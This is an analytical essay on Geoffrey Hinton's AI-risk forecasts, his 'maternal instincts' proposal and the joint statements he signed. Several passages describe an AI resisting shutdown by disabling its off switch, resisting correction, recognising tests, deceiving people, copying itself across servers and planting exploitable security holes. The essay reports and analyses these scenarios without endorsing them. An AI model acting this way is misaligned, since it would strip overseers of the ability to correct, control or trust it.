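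"Everybody I know" is also an odd sample. Hinton's friends include many of the people who built the technology and several who have spent years warning about it, and their opinions aren't independent of his. Anyone who averages expert estimates and enters Hinton at 15% counts the sceptics twice, once in their own right and once inside his number. The figure above 50% is better for this purpose, although it dates from mid-2024 and he may have changed his mind since.

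### His dates for superintelligence

| Date | Milestone | Hinton's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years away, or more |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years |
| December 2024 | AI smarter than people | 50% chance in 4 to 19 years |
| April 2025 | AGI | 10 years or less |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence | 10 to 20 years |
| July 2025 | Superintelligence | Fears it will come in 2029 |
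| May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within 10 years |
| October 2026 | Adapting to "alien beings" | "A couple of years" left |
| November 2026 | AI that develops its own successor | Close |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Closer than he had ever believed |

Hinton's timeline changed most in early 2023, when he gave up the idea that he would not live to see any of this. His estimate then barely changed for a while. In the Nobel interview he first said 5 to 20 years, then remembered that this was his guess from a year earlier and subtracted the year that had passed, making it 4 to 19.

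The dates Hinton gave in 2025 are less consistent, partly because they concern different things. The forecast of ten years or less, reported by Fortune, was for AGI, which could arrive well before superintelligence. Hinton feared the 2029 date but did not give it as his central estimate. He took it from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted human-level AI for that year.

In 2026 his language became more urgent but less precise. He predicted in New York that AI would pass the best mathematicians within a decade, and thought it might match Einstein within about twenty years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). By November he was telling Kennedy that developers were close to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds the next version of itself without human help. He told the Guardian that humanity would find out within a decade,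 if not sooner, whether it could manage the risks (Williams, 2026, *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*).

Hinton's extinction estimate hasn't changed as his predicted dates for superintelligence have moved closer. If superintelligence is coming sooner and governments have done little to prepare, the risk ought to go up, unless something has made him more hopeful about controlling it. He could fairly reply that the estimate is a gut feeling, too vague to need adjusting, but then readers can learn little from it except that he thinks the risk is worryingly high.

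### What other forecasters think

In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked in late 2023 how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (JLW Newsletter, 2026). Other accounts give a mean of 14.4%, which comes from a version of the question that added "within the next 100 years". The median for that version was also 5%.

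A third group was asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording affected the answers. Most of the invited researchers also didn't reply, and researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

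Still, Hinton's public estimate isn't unusual. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, which *If Anyone Builds It* cites, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that AI's effect would be "extremely bad". His private estimate is much further from the middle of the field.

Professional forecasters are far less worried. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on various global risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions about politics and economics, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They debated for months and were paid partly for persuading one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.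 For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The gap between these estimates and Hinton's 10 to 20% is bigger than it looks, because his covers less than half as many years.

Part of it is a disagreement about timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Someone who expects that milestone around 2050 has little reason to expect extinction by 2055, even if they share Hinton's worries about what would follow.

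People who work at AI companies often hold views closer to Hinton's. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger's estimate implies a higher rate of risk than Hinton's, which covers thirty years. Hubinger sees the newest models before almost anyone else, but people also take jobs like his because they were already worried.

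Academics outside the companies remain divided. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) presents answers from five experts, three of whom said no. Five people are far too few to show how common each view is.

*If Anyone Builds It* objects to asking for a single probability. One person might say 50% because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Hinton seems closer to the second. He told Kennedy that people could still do many things to prevent extinction but were not putting in nearly enough effort. His number is therefore partly a forecast of what governments and companies will do.

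### The radiologists

Hinton's most famous forecast was wrong. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. A commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* calculated that the ten-year deadline would fall in November 2026.

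That month has passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than at the time of the forecast. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting much longer for their results.

Hinton has corrected his prediction about radiologists more than once. At the AI for Good summit, he said he had meant only that AI would read the images, with radiologists checking the results, and that he was wrong "by about a factor of three" on the timing. He partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism. By June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he took more of the blame and called it "a bad prediction".

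One mistake was economic. Suppose AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, and the lower cost leads doctors to order three times as many. Hospitals then need one and a half times as many radiologists. Economists call demand *elastic* when it responds this strongly to price. Hinton thinks demand for call-centre work is much less elastic, so he still expects AI to replace the people who do it.

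Hinton also misunderstood what radiologists do. He based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also discuss treatment with patients and colleagues, and some perform image-guided procedures. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

The technical half of the forecast has held up much better than the rest. AI now matches or beats the average radiologist on many narrow tasks, but Hinton was wrong to predict hospital staffing directly from what AI would be able to do. He makes a similar jump in his extinction estimate, from what a network will be able to do to what will happen in the world. Slow and cautious institutions kept radiologists in work, and they might also be slow to give AI the power it would need to take over, although a system that breaks into computers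 would not need their approval.

### Who has been too slow

Hinton expected too much of AI in radiology, but before 2023 he underestimated its progress overall. Most other forecasters did too, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

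Todd expected faster progress than most, but his forecast was still too low. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Hinton's estimate in May that AI would overtake the best mathematicians within ten years looks cautious by comparison.

This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to Hinton's number. If they gave a low figure because they expected slow progress, they should now raise it. But someone who predicts the speed of AI correctly can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone, which benchmark scores don't measure. Company leaders, whose forecasts of progress were the closest, range from very worried to hardly worried at all.

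### Jensen Huang's attack

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models. On Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September 2026, he said of Hinton: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." He added that the 10 to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported Huang's remarks and the response Hinton gave the Guardian in October.

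Hinton answered that his figure was a warning about a serious risk, not a specific prediction. He argued that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. He also said that people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction a few years earlier, and that "it's all happened."

Huang is right that the number has no scientific basis, and Hinton himself had called it a wild guess. But "all" is false. Hinton spent decades correctly predicting that neural networks would work when most of his field thought they wouldn't, and Nvidia owes much of its value to their success. Huang also has an obvious interest in people not worrying about AI, but neither that interest nor Hinton's fame shows who is right.

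The bus comparison is a good argument for taking a risk of this size seriously without an exact probability. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, applied to eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of safety research. The comparison is a weaker argument for halting AI, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, whereas a halt would delay medicines and other benefits for an unknown length of time. The decision to halt depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.4%, 15% or 50%.

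Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years is also a forecast, but nobody will ever be able to show that it was wrong. People still being here in 2054 wouldn't disprove it, because he thought that was the most likely outcome.

### An AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027

In November 2026, Hinton made a testable forecast. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian, as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style “Blackout*. He meant a cyberattack. Booth (2026), who conducted the interview, described it in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* as something like a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Hinton repeated the warning to Channel 4 News later that month.

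*AI教父辛顿* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Guardian interview, illustrates the scale with a long, widespread power cut or a week in which the world's financial system can't function. According to the account, Hinton compared the summer's attack on Hugging Face to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that released little radiation but frightened the public.

The accounts differ on who would be responsible. The Chinese version describes hackers using AI as a weapon and rules out a machine rebellion, while Landymore includes AI systems acting on their own. The quoted words fit either case, so both should count.

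Hinton set no thresholds, but a fair reading would require a failure of electricity, banking or trading that affects millions of people for at least a day, before the end of 2027. Investigators would also have to find that AI did much of the work and that the attackers probably couldn't have managed without it. The last condition matters because hackers now use AI routinely, so almost any big attack in 2027 will involve some. Another break-in at a single company wouldn't be enough, nor would an ordinary software failure like the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

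He gave no probability for this warning. He said "we'll see" it, so if 2028 begins without such an attack, he will have made another wrong short-term prediction, much as he did about radiologists. If the attack happens, it will support his fears about misuse and poor security, but it will support his takeover argument only if the AI chose the target itself.

He expects the damage to be recoverable and hopes it will make "world leaders other than Trump" take notice.

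## How did Hinton use his Nobel Prize, and what safety research does he want?

Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics gave his warnings a bigger audience, although he won it for work unrelated to AI's dangers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) honoured him and John Hopfield "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural ...". Hopfield designed a network that stores patterns and can recover one from a damaged copy. Hinton built on it to make the Boltzmann machine, which learns patterns from examples.

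Hinton was staying in a cheap hotel in California when Stockholm called in the middle of the night to tell him he had won the Nobel Prize in Physics. He suspected a hoax, then wondered for a couple of days whether he was dreaming. He later told the Nobel Prize interviewer that he put the chance of a psychologist winning the physics prize at one in two million, and the chance of winning it in a dream at one in two.

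### Science in the lecture, danger in the interviews

Hinton's Nobel lecture on 8 December was all science. His slides, published as *Boltzmann Machines* (Hinton, 2024), describe a network whose units are either on or off. Every connection between two units has a weight. To find the network's energy, add up the weights between all the pairs of units that are on together and change the sign. Once the network has settled down, it spends more time in states with lower energy:

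probability of a state ∝ e^(−energy)

A state with an energy of −5 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as one with an energy of −4.

Training has two phases. In the wake phase, the computer fixes some of the units to match a real image and lets the others settle. In the sleep phase it lets all the units run freely, so that the network generates images of its own, which Hinton calls dreaming. Each weight then changes as follows:

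change in weight = step size × (share of the time both units are on when awake − share when dreaming)

If two units are on together 60% of the time when the network is awake and 40% when it is dreaming, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.02. On average, these changes make the dreams look more like the real images.

The original method was too slow to be practical. A faster version helped researchers get deep networks working between 2006 and 2011, but they found other ways to start the training and stopped using it. Hinton compared it to an enzyme because it helped the field make a transition and then wasn't needed. The chatbots he warns about learn by backpropagation instead, so the prize is weaker evidence of his authority on them than it might seem.

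Hinton warned about the dangers of AI in interviews that autumn and in his banquet speech on 10 December, which covered both misuse and loss of control. In a telephone interview for the Nobel Prize website, recorded just after he learned he had won, he said everybody knows that the world needs to stop burning carbon, and the difficulty is finding the political will. He had no comparable solution for AI. He hoped the prize would make him more credible "when I say these things really do understand what they're saying".

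In the interview of 6 December he was less worried about biased AI than many researchers are. He argued that engineers can freeze a model's weights and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. He called this the Volkswagen effect, after the company that cheated in emissions tests. He may have been too optimistic, because a model with frozen weights can still identify a situation as a possible test, as Gemini did in the simulated AI laboratory.

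Hinton also used his first day as a laureate to attack the head of OpenAI. "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman," he told reporters, according to *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton* (Hetzner, 2024). He explained that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". The student, Ilya Sutskever, had joined three other board members in dismissing Altman in November 2023. Sutskever quickly regretted it, and Altman was back within days.

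None of the prize money Hinton has accounted for went to AI safety. His half of the 11 million kronor was worth about half a million US dollars. He gave half of his share to a Canadian organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He offered the rest to Terrence Sejnowski, because the two had agreed in the 1980s to split the money if only one won a Nobel for the Boltzmann machine. Sejnowski refused it, so they used it to set up a prize in his name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

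### A third of the computing power

On research, Hinton mainly wants AI companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety. He has changed both the share and the resource it applies to. In June 2023 he suggested that governments encourage the companies to put "comparable resources" into understanding how AI might try to take control, as reported in the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*. That October he signed a joint paper asking for at least a third of budgets to go to safety. The Logic noted at the time that he and Bengio had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

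By June 2024 he was asking for 20 to 30% of computing resources for safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In April 2025 he said "like a third" of computing power, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. For comparison, a one-to-one ratio gives safety half of the total, a third gives it one unit for every two used for everything else, and 20% gives it one for every four.

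Hinton wants companies to run "lots of empirical experiments" on AI that is slightly less smart than people, while people still have a chance of staying in control. These experiments need computing power because they involve training and running large models. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company disbanded the team within a year.

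Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of computing power going to safety would have shrunk as the company grew. If a company with 100 units of computing power promises 20 to safety, and still provides 20 when it has 500, the share falls from 20% to 4%.

Little is publicly known about what the laboratories now spend on safety. CBS asked every AI company mentioned in its 2025 report how much of its computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. In January 2026, Hinton said in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) that 99% of corporate investment went to making AI smarter and 1% to safety. The article gives no source for these figures, and at the 2023 conference he had used the same ratio for people, saying that 99 were making AI better for every one trying to stop it from taking over. He probably means the ratio as a figure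 of speech. If it were literally true of computing power, the companies would have to multiply safety's share by 33 to meet his demand.

A company that wanted to report its share honestly would first have to decide what to divide by. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 600 to serve customers, 300 to train its next model and 100 for research experiments. If 30 of the research units go to safety, the company could truthfully report any of these figures:

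- 30 / 1,000 = 3% of all its computing power
- 30 / 400 = 7.5% of what it spends on training and research
- 30 / 100 = 30% of what it spends on research experiments

The last figure almost meets Hinton's demand and the first is nowhere near it.

Deciding what counts as safety is harder. Anthropic's training on stories about well-behaved AIs was safety work, but a model that behaves well is also a better product. Training a model to follow instructions could count as safety, product development or both. A legal requirement to devote a third of computing power to safety would give companies a strong reason to relabel existing work as safety research. Computing power is also only one of the things safety research needs, and extra chips won't help much without good experiments to run on them.

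Hinton doesn't expect companies to do this voluntarily, since a company that diverted a third of its chips would fall behind the others. He told BNN Bloomberg that companies might not object "if all of them had to do it". In December 2024 he said on BBC radio that only government regulation could force the big companies to do more safety research, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*.

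On the day of the prize, Hinton said in the University of Toronto's *In his words* that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities they need. This may be a more practical suggestion. If the researchers worked outside the companies, regulators could count the chip-hours they received without deciding which of a company's own projects were about safety. The companies would probably object to letting outsiders experiment on their best models.

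### Maternal instincts

For most of his campaign, Hinton said far more about how much safety research companies should do than about what that research should try. In July 2025 he told One Decision that the only hope was to make superintelligent AI benevolent, and added, "We don't know how to do that." On 12 August, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he offered a model for benevolent AI.

Hinton said that companies were trying to keep AI systems submissive to people, and that this would fail because much smarter systems would find ways around the controls. He wanted developers to build in "maternal instincts" instead, so that AI systems "really care about people" even when they are more powerful than people. Egan reported in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton based the idea on his usual example of a baby controlling its mother.

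A superintelligence might be able to remove such an instinct from itself. Hinton thinks most AI mothers wouldn't want to, "because they don't want us to die". This is a good argument, because a system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and one that cared about people would see that ceasing to care might get them killed. But it would protect a flawed instinct for the same reason. An AI that cared about keeping people alive and little else might never let anyone do anything dangerous, and it would resist correction.

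Hinton said "most", so he also needs an answer for the AI mothers that do turn against people. He now says that "the only thing to take care of a rogue superintelligence is another superintelligence". In June 2023 he said he wasn't convinced that a good AI trying to stop a bad one could get control. He doesn't seem to have explained what changed his mind, though his proposal depends on caring AIs being able to stop rogue ones. If one rogue system can defeat many caring ones, then nearly all systems have to be caring, including those made by criminals and hostile governments.

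#### What developers would have to train

Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build the instinct. Developers would have to make a system care about people in general, including those who aren't its customers, and about what is good for them as well as what they approve of. It would also have to keep caring in situations very different from its training.

Hinton thinks training an AI is much like raising a child. Rewards and punishments help, but demonstrating good behaviour matters more, and he complains that chatbots learn from everything on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. Anthropic's results with stories about well-behaved AIs give this some support. But a model that doesn't care might score as well on a test of caring as one that does, if it has learned what a caring assistant would say.

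Even real caring might not make a system easy to switch off. Stuart Russell's coffee robot raised its expected score by 0.1 when it disabled its off switch. Suppose the robot's score also includes people's welfare, multiplied by a number c that represents how much it cares, and that it expects disabling the switch to reduce their welfare by h. It will leave the switch alone if:

c × h > 0.1

With h at 0.05, the robot needs a c above 2. If the robot believes that people are better off when it is running, h is negative. The more it cares about people, the more reason it then has to disable the switch, just as a mother would stop her toddler from locking her out of the house even if the toddler wanted to.

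The example of a baby controlling its mother is also weaker evidence than Hinton needs. In December 2024, when he was already using it, he said that there isn't much difference in intelligence between a baby and its mother and that "evolution had to put a lot of work" into the baby's control over her. Developers would have to do that work in a few years, for a much larger gap in intelligence. A baby also controls very little. It can make its mother feed it at night, but she decides where they live and whether it has a bath.

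Even if the proposal worked as well as Hinton hopes, AI systems would make most of the important decisions. By the usual definition that would be an AI takeover, though a kind one. Hinton seems willing to accept this. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said in Las Vegas.

#### The replies

Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher and longtime friend of Hinton's, disagreed with him at the same conference. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said, and called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". Her objection is strongest against the version of his idea in which people end up as well-cared-for infants. But it doesn't answer Hinton's question of how people will keep their agency once machines are much smarter than they are. Li thinks of AI as a powerful tool, and tools don't usually have goals that people need to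 worry about.

Hinton and Li shared a stage at Ai4 a year later and still disagreed. Hinton said developers had to make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves", according to Vegas PBS's *The Future of AI*. Li criticised both "doomerism" and "total utopian talk".

Yann LeCun saw Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes LeCun's plan for "objective-driven AI", meaning systems designed so that they can pursue only the goals people give them, within fixed guardrails. These guardrails would range from broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans, to simple rules, such as not running people over. LeCun compares them to the instincts that evolution gave animals, and notes that parental instincts also lead people to protect helpless creatures of other species.

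LeCun and Hinton disagree more than this suggests. LeCun wants AI to be subservient, which Hinton says won't work. LeCun also wants engineers to build the guardrails into the system's design, while Hinton expects a system to learn to care from examples, with no guarantee that it will. LeCun's approach would be safer if engineers could manage it. A rule about kitchen knives is fairly easy to specify, but nobody knows how to write down empathy in a form that a machine can check before it acts. If engineers train a network to recognise empathy instead, they have the same problem as Hinton, because nothing guarantees that the network will learn it correctly.

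Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI after Altman's dismissal and now heads the alignment company Softmax, had a different objection. He expects AI systems to keep deceiving people and resisting shutdown, but he would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values. Collaboration may work well while each side needs the other, but a superintelligence might not need people. It would then have to value the relationship for its own sake, which is very close to the caring that Hinton wants to build.

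Hinton's proposal that AI systems should care about people is mostly the ordinary alignment problem with a more specific goal. Training a system to have that goal and checking whether the training worked are as hard as before. The choice of goal still matters, because a system that cares about people would refuse to help a terrorist, while an obedient one might not. Hinton told Ma in September 2026 that the main concern of today's systems was "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not people's well-being. The drawback of his approach is that a caring system might also refuse a reasonable order, including an order to shut down.

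### Lectures, a charity and a gift

Hinton co-founded and hosts the Hinton Lectures, a series of public lectures in Toronto, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *Renowned AI researcher Paul Christiano announced as 2026 lecturer* (2026). Christiano gave the 2026 lectures over three evenings, from 9 to 11 November. The insurer Manulife presented the series, and the telecoms company Telus sponsored the evenings. The founding partners were the Global Risk Institute and the AI Safety Foundation, a registered Canadian charity that promotes education and research on catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation also runs an AI Safety Week and gives a journalism prize, the CJF Hinton Award.

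The lectures give other people's arguments a larger audience, and these can be more alarming than Hinton's. Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined a takeover as a situation in which ordinary people, or even Donald Trump, would be as powerless against the AI systems as "you or me" against the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a Canadian journalist's account of the lectures, begins, "It's hard to believe I'm writing this." Wells had read about the same risks before, but they felt more real and urgent when he heard two leading experts describe them in person. One journalist's reaction is only weak evidence that the lectures change minds, and the organisers' pages don't give a budget or an audience figure.

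The best-documented funding for Hinton's campaign is a US$700,000 gift from Good Ventures, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The University of Toronto announced the gift in January 2026. It goes through the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society, and supports Hinton's work as what the university calls a "global ambassador for AI safety". The gift therefore pays mainly for advocacy rather than the experiments he wants companies to run.

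### What the prize changed

Before he collected the prize, Hinton predicted that it would "make people take me more seriously". The University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton* reported that strangers were asking him for selfies and that a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom. Journalists and podcasters sent him many requests. He was also invited to a webinar with Nobel Peace Prize laureates on whether AI should help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He thought giving AI that role was a bad idea.

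The invitation to the webinar probably depended on the prize. Most of the other evidence is harder to interpret, because Hinton was already famous and had both a large audience and prominent critics. A year before the prize, CP24 (2023) ran a report under a headline about the world heeding his warnings. On the same day, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Toronto AI company Cohere, published a blog post calling existential fear of AI a distraction.

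Hinton appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025 and briefed US senators at the Capitol in September 2026. His Nobel Prize may only partly explain these audiences, because AI became much more capable in the two years after he won, which gave politicians more reason to listen to anyone who understood the technology. The Capitol briefing came only weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack may have done more than the prize to attract senators.

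Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto, said that Hinton's advocacy had given AI risks "a new level of public visibility" and made them harder for sceptics to dismiss. Grosse knows the subject well but isn't neutral, since he also works on Anthropic's alignment team and Hinton credits Grosse with persuading him to go public. Jensen Huang still dismissed all of Hinton's predictions in 2026, despite the prize.

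A better test would be to compare Hinton with Bengio, who has similar worries and shared the Turing Award with him but has no Nobel. If the prize mattered much, Hinton's press coverage and official invitations should have risen relative to Bengio's after October 2024. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

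## What do the joint statements and papers he signed ask for?

Other people drafted most of the documents that carry Hinton's name. Of the seven best known since 2023, he co-wrote one, signed four, endorsed a letter by staff of AI companies, and advised on a scientific report that deliberately made no recommendations. The demands range from attention to AI risk to a ban on building superintelligence.

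### A single sentence

Hinton is the first signatory listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco non-profit released on 30 May 2023. The whole text is 22 words long. The signatories say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The AI researcher David Krueger suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a letter. Two months earlier, a longer letter had asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed that letter, but Hinton didn't. Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

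The sentence drew far more support from the industry, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signing. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers at the launch, and the total later passed 1,000. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign, and The Decoder noted that neither did Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist.

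The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge". A researcher who worries privately about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and seeing eminent colleagues on a public list makes it easier to speak up. The statement probably achieved that. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, replied that his government was looking at it "very carefully", and that November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. But the sentence required no action, so a company could sign it without changing anything it did.

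### The plan in *Science*

Five months later, Hinton helped write a much more detailed paper. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments and companies should do about it. He and his co-authors released it with a policy supplement while Britain was preparing for the Bletchley summit, Common Dreams reported in *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul.

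The 25 authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and four scholars at Chinese universities. None listed a leading AI company as an employer, though one had joined Google DeepMind by the time the paper came out and another advised the company. Russell, also a co-author, complained in a press release from the University of Oxford (2024) that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies.

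The authors thought governments had little time. Companies were tripling their spending on training the best models every year. Each year, chips also became 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. If all three trends continued, the effective computing power behind the best model would grow each year by a factor of:

3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

Two years of that would multiply it by about 110, and a major law can easily take longer than two years to pass.

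#### How control could slip away

Bengio and colleagues begin with harms that AI could cause even under human control, such as deeper inequality, mass manipulation, surveillance and help for terrorists. They then explain how a system might acquire a harmful goal. Somebody could build the goal in on purpose. The reward used in training could leave out something people care about, so that the system follows its instructions literally without doing what people intended. Or the system could encounter a situation that its training didn't cover.

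A capable system with such a goal might win people's trust, acquire money and form alliances with people or other AI systems. It might copy itself across servers, as computer worms do. An AI that writes software could leave security holes in the code and exploit them later.

Much of this is Hinton's usual argument about subgoals, but the paper also describes how people could give power away to AI systems that never sought it. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people, a bank that pays staff to check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies, governments and armies could each cut back on checking for sensible reasons, until AI systems were making most of the decisions that matter.

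LeCun's objection that machines have no urge to dominate doesn't apply to this argument. A better objection is that people who hand over decisions can usually take them back. But that becomes harder once they have dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work, and a company that takes decisions back alone still has to compete with companies that haven't.

#### A third of the research budget

The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a demand Hinton later restated in terms of computing power. The research would cover far more than the risk of AI takeover, including work on making systems honest, understanding how they reach decisions, testing them for dangerous abilities, reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks.

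"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper Hinton co-wrote, asks major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The paper cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, but it doesn't explain the one-third figure. It calls that share "comparable" to spending on capabilities, which is generous, because a company could meet the target and still spend twice as much on making its models more powerful.

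The authors admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve these problems in time. They also write that more computing power alone won't solve them, though it can make a model more capable. This suggests that a share of the budget, which also pays for researchers, is a better target than the share of computing power Hinton now asks for.

#### Duties for governments and companies

Bengio and colleagues want governments to:

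- fund expert regulators who can act quickly;
- make companies report incidents, register frontier models and protect whistleblowers;
- monitor the use of supercomputers;
- require companies to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development, including the ability to inspect its workings and fine-tune it;
- hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented;
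- prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable models, to halt it if necessary, and to require security that can keep out state hackers.

Companies would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aircraft makers already do this. The burden of proof would move to the developer, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that a model is dangerous before acting. Until the laws were ready, companies would make *if-then commitments*. For example, a company might promise that if a model proves able to break into a bank unaided, the company won't deploy it until specified protections are in place.

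The paper applies the same idea to legislation. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities, and would relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on such rules, because someone who expects slow progress gives up little by accepting requirements that apply only if progress is fast.

It depends on good tests, though, and the authors concede that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. If a test catches such an ability four times out of five, and five companies each have a model with it, on average one company will escape the rules. The paper's remedies are wide safety margins and safety cases. But a safety case relies on much the same tests, and the company writing it wants to release the model.

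#### What has become law or practice

Parts of the plan are now law in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay (The Next Web, *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches*, 2026). EU officials can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can have it withdrawn from the European market. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires incident reports and protects some whistleblowers. The paper deserves only limited credit for the European rules, because the EU had been working on the Act since 2021.

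If-then commitments have become common. Anthropic published such a policy before the paper first appeared, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to set out their own. Some developers now write safety cases too. But the companies still mostly choose their own thresholds, although the authors asked for independent scrutiny.

The more burdensome demands have not been met. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to develop a frontier model, and no leading company has shown that it spends a third of its research budget on safety. Outside testing before release can also depend on politics. Reuters reported that the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026.

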